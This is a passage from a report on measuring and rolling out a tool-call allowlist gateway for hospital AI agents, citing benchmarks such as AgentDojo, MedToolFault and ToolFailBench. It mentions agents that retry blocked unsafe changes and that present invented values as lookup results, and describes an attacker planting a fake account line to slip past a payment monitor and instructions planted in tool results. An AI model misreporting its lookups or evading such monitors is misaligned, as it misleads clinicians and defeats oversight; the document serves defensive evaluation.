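Precision depends heavily on how rare unwanted calls are. If half the calls in a benchmark were attacks, the first baseline would have a precision of 93 per cent instead of 5, with the same recall and the same share of legitimate calls flagged. A hospital should therefore ignore any precision figure from a vendor's benchmark. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the share of legitimate calls flagged, is better for comparing systems because it doesn't depend on how common unwanted calls are. In the example, the update raises it from 13 to 59.

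The false-flag rate per conversation is also much higher than the rate per call, and clinicians will judge the gateway by how often it interrupts a conversation. If false flags occur at random, the first baseline would wrongly flag at least one call in about a quarter of conversations with five calls, and in 80 per cent of conversations with 27 calls, the average in PhysicianBench. With the updated baseline, these shares fall to 6 and 27 per cent. Real false flags probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower all four numbers.

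### How often monitors flag harmless work

Zheng and colleagues cite a finding that formal monitors, which check an agent's calls against written logical rules, fire on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The figure comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They ran no agents themselves. Instead, they replayed the published AgentDojo logs for GPT-4o through a monitor with five rules. Each rule requires an earlier approval before one kind of risky action:

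- Deleting or cancelling something.
- Switching off a protection.
- Paying money.
- Sending data out.
- Changing a setting or operating a device.

The monitor fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 22.0 to 37.8 per cent. The monitor also fired on 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, so an alert was 2.4 times as likely in a successful attack as in a harmless run. If 1 run in 250 contained a successful attack, about 99 alerts in 100 would be false. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the monitor's general rules could help choose runs for human review but are too imprecise to block calls.

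The 29.3 per cent rate is weak evidence of how well approval rules work, because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. Each run has only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore fired on any risky kind of action, whether or not a real user would have agreed to it. That explains why the rate was 79.2 per cent in banking, where ordinary tasks involve payments, and 11.1 per cent in travel.

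Approvals are much more common in customer-service conversations. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents have to confirm changes with the user. A clinician who talks with an agent could also confirm an order before the agent drafts it, so the same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms in a hospital, though the reduction can't be calculated from the AgentDojo logs.

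More specific rules also reduced false alarms. When the payment rule fired only for a payee who had not appeared in earlier account data, the share of 25 harmless banking runs that raised false alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. But an attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line formatted like an account entry, which cleared 94 per cent of the banking runs the rule had flagged.

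Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer cleared any runs, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. For `export_record`, a hospital could similarly accept a specialist's address only if it came from a lookup in the hospital's directory. An attacker who controlled the directory could still get around this check.

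Results like these also depend on how the tester sorts tools into categories. Kekatos and colleagues' software first treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of an approval, so it wrongly matched Slack tools. Correcting this and a second matching error lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent. Across four ways of sorting the tools, the rate ranged from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent. A hospital should check its risk labels by hand before trusting a rate calculated from them.

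### What a missing tool costs

A false-block rate counts every false block equally, although some are much more serious than others. To estimate how serious a block was, the hospital has to look at what the agent did next. The agent may have found another permitted way to get the information, reported that it was missing, or answered without it.

Suppose that, of the 114 false blocks left in the invented example, the agent found another route in 20, reported the gap in 80 and answered without the information in 14. The blocking rule gives a weight of 1 to a result the clinician looks up herself and 20 to advice given without it. If finding another route counts as 0, the average is 3.2 per block. The 14 answers given without the information make up 78 per cent of the total, so finding them matters much more than reducing the other 100.

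*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how agents behave when a tool fails. MedToolFault introduces tool faults into clinical tasks, such as finding a test result or creating an order, in a simulated health record. The researchers tested eight small open models, one of them in two settings. The models failed in 32.2 to 67.8 per cent of the evaluations with a fault, counting only tasks that the same model had solved without faults.

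None of the six kinds of fault is a policy refusal, where neither rewording the call nor repeating it should help. The nearest is interface drift, where the server rejects a search by `patient` because the field is now named `subject`. The agent gets an explicit error, as it would from a gateway, but it can correct the request and succeed. A temporary service error goes away on a retry. The rest include old results, another patient's data and writes that time out, where the agent may not detect that something went wrong.

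The failure rates therefore can't be used to measure the effect of a block. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't expect a small model to cope well when a tool it needs doesn't work, though larger models may do better.

The same study shows why a count of unsafe actions can mislead in medical tasks too. Zhan and colleagues used MedGuard, a layer that checks tool results and tries to recover from faults, on tasks in which agents had to act on data from outside sources. An unsafe result here means a forbidden change to the record, such as a duplicate order.

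| Model | Tasks completed safely, without MedGuard | Tasks completed safely, with MedGuard | Unsafe results, without MedGuard | Unsafe results, with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 519 of 732 | 726 of 732 | 62 of 435 | 0 of 435 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 481 of 732 | 297 of 732 | 12 of 435 | 0 of 435 |

Unsafe results fell to zero for both models. GPT-OSS-20B completed almost every task, while Qwen3.5-9B completed far fewer than before. Even without faults, Qwen completed 69 of 138 tasks, down from 125.

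MedGuard's error messages may explain the new failures. It replaced detailed messages with a general notice that verification had failed. In the logs of every newly failed case, Qwen then repeated invalid requests and never made the required change. Zhan and colleagues did not test a version that kept the detailed messages, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Zheng and colleagues tested different notices in their computer-administration tasks. After a justified block, four small models retried the unsafe change 48.2 per cent of the time when the notice reported a version conflict and showed a possibly outdated copy of the record, but only 1.6 per cent of the time when it named the failed condition. Retries distort the measures, since one missing tool can produce five flagged calls in a row. A hospital should count each missing tool once per request and report retries separately.

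### Calculations with and without tools

A more direct way to measure the effect of a missing tool is to run the same tasks with and without it. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical calculations. Giving the models task-specific calculators cut wrong answers from 64 to 4.8 per cent for GPT-based agents and from 88 to 16 per cent for LLaMA-based ones. By those figures, blocking the calculators would have caused about 59 more wrong answers per 100 calculations for the GPT-based agents.

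The study is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models are much better at arithmetic. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, cites a similar result for *AgentMD*, a system that built more than 2,000 risk calculators from medical papers. It answered 87.7 per cent of risk questions correctly, compared with 40.9 per cent for GPT-4 alone, also an old model. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) is a newer, harder benchmark in which the agent gathers patient data from records and has to choose appropriate calculators as the context changes.

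The hospital can run its own version of this test by giving the current agent 200 past questions with known answers, first with the full set of tools and then with only those in the baseline. The difference in correct answers measures the baseline's effect on that agent's accuracy. Leaving out `calculate_dose` will probably have a small effect if the model does arithmetic well. Leaving out `read_labs` will probably have a large one, because no model can work out a patient's potassium from general knowledge.

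### Calls that agents skip or don't need

The comparison with full access is necessary because agents also skip tools they are allowed to use. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 single-question tasks, 200 of them medical. The agent needs a tool for 750 tasks and should answer the other 250 directly. The tools return made-up values that differ from what a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory is easy to spot.

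Across 19 models, agents skipped the tool in 11.8 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks that needed it, even though nothing blocked them from using it. So if a hospital finds that its agent answers a fifth of questions without a necessary lookup, the baseline allowlist may have little to do with it. If the agent skips 20 per cent of needed lookups with full access and 26 per cent with the baseline, the baseline accounts for only the extra 6 points, and adding tools to it won't fix the rest.

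Unneeded calls varied far more between models. Seventeen models called a tool in at most 1.6 per cent of the tasks that didn't need one, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in 77.7 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 98.4 per cent. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B, made no unneeded calls. A hospital that switched from a model that rarely makes unneeded calls to one that often does could see its out-of-baseline calls multiply even if nothing was wrong with the baseline.

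Soni left two other models out of the main results because they made no valid tool calls when they needed to. For one of them, the software that reads the model's output may have been partly responsible. Some of the two models' answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. A clinician reading such an answer would assume the lookup had happened, so the hospital has to count lookups from the gateway's log rather than from what the agent writes.

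### Rolling out enforcement

These problems are easier to fix before the gateway starts blocking calls. A careful rollout has five steps, though the order is a recommendation and no hospital appears to have published a test of it:

1. Replay past conversations against the baseline.
2. Run the gateway in observe-only mode.
3. Have clinicians label a sample of calls.
4. Enforce the baseline on high-risk tools.
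5. Review refusals, then extend enforcement to other tools.

Replay is quick and finds obvious omissions. If half of all dose questions fall outside the baseline because somebody forgot `calculate_dose`, an afternoon of replay will show it. Like Shavit's replays, this method doesn't show how the agent would react to a block, and it can't include requests that clinicians never made because the old system couldn't handle them.

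Observe-only mode then tests the baseline on current work. It should run long enough to cover nights, weekends and the arrival of new doctors, who ask different questions. Checks on the role ceiling and the open patient chart should still block calls from the first day, because there is little reason to let an agent read the wrong patient's record just to measure how often this happens.

Ahn recommends testing clinical agents in prospective silent trials, and then in studies in normal work, before they influence patient care. In a silent trial, the agent runs on live cases but clinicians don't act on its answers. Observe-only mode is a smaller test in which clinicians use the agent as usual but the allowlist isn't enforced, and a new agent needs both tests.

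### Labelling a sample of calls

The reviewers need to see the clinician's messages, the earlier tool results and the full call, but they shouldn't be told whether the gateway flagged it, because that would influence their judgement. They can label each call "needed", "unneeded but harmless" or "unwanted". Two clinicians should label each call independently, at least at first.

Precision is easy to estimate this way. If the reviewers label 200 of the 600 flagged calls in the invented example and find 10 unwanted ones, the estimate for all 600 is 30. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the missed calls are among the 9,400 that the gateway didn't flag, and only 10 of those are unwanted. A random sample of 500 would contain none of the 10 about 59 per cent of the time. If the hospital found none, it could rule out only totals above about 56 unwanted calls among the 9,400, so recall could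 be as low as 35 per cent.

The hospital can get a better estimate of recall by planting attacks and mistakes in a test system with invented patients and counting how many the gateway catches. This measures recall only for the cases somebody thought of, so the random sample is still useful for finding mistakes nobody expected.

Language models could label more calls than clinicians have time for, but their labels need checking. Soni used a fixed set of rules and two models to label each result. Agreement between all three was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For unneeded tool calls it was only 0.23, even though the raters gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time. When a label is rare, raters can agree almost every time by answering no. Unwanted calls in a hospital will be rarer still, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that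 the labels are reliable.

### Enforcing the baseline in stages

Enforcement can start with the tools that change or send something. The ten-tool example has only three of these, mistakes with them are hard to reverse, and blocking one seldom leaves the agent without information it needs for its answer. Enforcement can extend to the read tools once the labelled sample shows few false blocks. The reference tools may never need blocking.

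The hospital should write down its limits before each stage, as Noyan did before testing the classifier. For example, it might require that fewer than 2 per cent of conversations contain a false block and that no refusal in the sample led to an unsafe answer. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project will be tempted to accept whatever rate they get.

In the first weeks, somebody should read every refusal and what the agent did next. Later, they can read a sample, plus every refusal in an urgent case and every one after which the agent gave advice without the missing result. Ahn also lists clinicians' workload as something to measure, and that should include the time spent reviewing refusals.

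### Signs of a bad baseline

The clearest sign of over-blocking is that clinicians repeatedly approve the same tool. If they approve `read_labs` in 95 of every 100 interaction checks where the agent asks for it, the tool probably belongs in the baseline for that task, either always or only when a kidney warning appears. Because clinicians may have approved some prompts without reading them, the hospital should label a sample of the approved calls before changing the baseline, particularly if the tool sends data.

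Workarounds are harder to see because they produce no refusals. A doctor may pick the broadest task every time, type the kidney result into the chat herself, or press the emergency button for routine work. The hospital can count how often clinicians start with each task and how often they press the button. If one ward uses the broadest task for 80 per cent of its conversations and the others use it for 20 per cent, the hospital has reason to ask that ward why.

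The most dangerous sign is an answer the agent gave without doing the lookup it needed. For example, the hospital can search for answers that mention kidney function in conversations with no logged `read_labs` call. Some will be harmless, such as when the clinician supplied the result. The others need review even if the gateway blocked nothing. This search matters most when the software hides tools from the agent.

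Most of these signs lead to adding tools, so over several years the baselines would drift towards the role ceiling. Each review should also look for tools that nobody has used for a task in, say, six months. Some will be there for rare cases, so the reviewers should check the recorded reason for including each tool and remove it only if nobody can defend keeping it.

### What the audit log has to record

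These checks depend on details that many logs leave out. Kekatos and colleagues examined three sets of agent test data and found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 runs in the second set and 2 of 571 records in the third. None of the three sets had real timestamps. Data like these are not enough to calculate approvals per clinician or added delay.

One proposal is to record twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and trust domain. The trust domain can distinguish an entry in the hospital's directory from text in an email. To revise a baseline, a hospital also needs to know which versions of the baseline, model and tool were in use, and whether the gateway allowed, held or refused the call.

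The gateway should write these fields from what it observes. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, one guard relied on the record version that the model wrote in its request, and Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong version in 43.7 per cent of its requests. Across three models, that guard let unsafe changes through in 4.9 per cent of cases. The same guard let none through when the software used its own record of what the model had read.

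### When tools or models change

A tool can change even when nobody has edited the baseline. A supplier may rename a field, as in MedToolFault's interface drift, and a permitted call will start to fail. Or `read_labs` may begin to return free-text comments, where an attacker could plant an instruction. The gateway can compare each tool's name, description and arguments with the approved version every day and report any difference to somebody. It also needs to compare the fields in the results, because the new comments wouldn't appear in the tool's description. A new tool should stay out of every baseline until somebody has labelled its risk.

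A new model needs to be measured again even if the tools stay the same. MedGuard helped one model and badly hurt another on the same tasks, and Soni's results show how much models differ in how they call tools. The hospital can keep a few hundred labelled conversations as a fixed test and run every new model on them, with and without the baseline, before switching to it. The recorded conversations contain the old model's calls, so the new model has to run the tasks itself on the test system.

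After switching models, the hospital can return the read tools to observe-only mode for a week or two while still enforcing the allowlist on tools that change or send something. If false blocks rise, it can restore the old model while it finds out whether the new one needs different tools or is making unnecessary calls.
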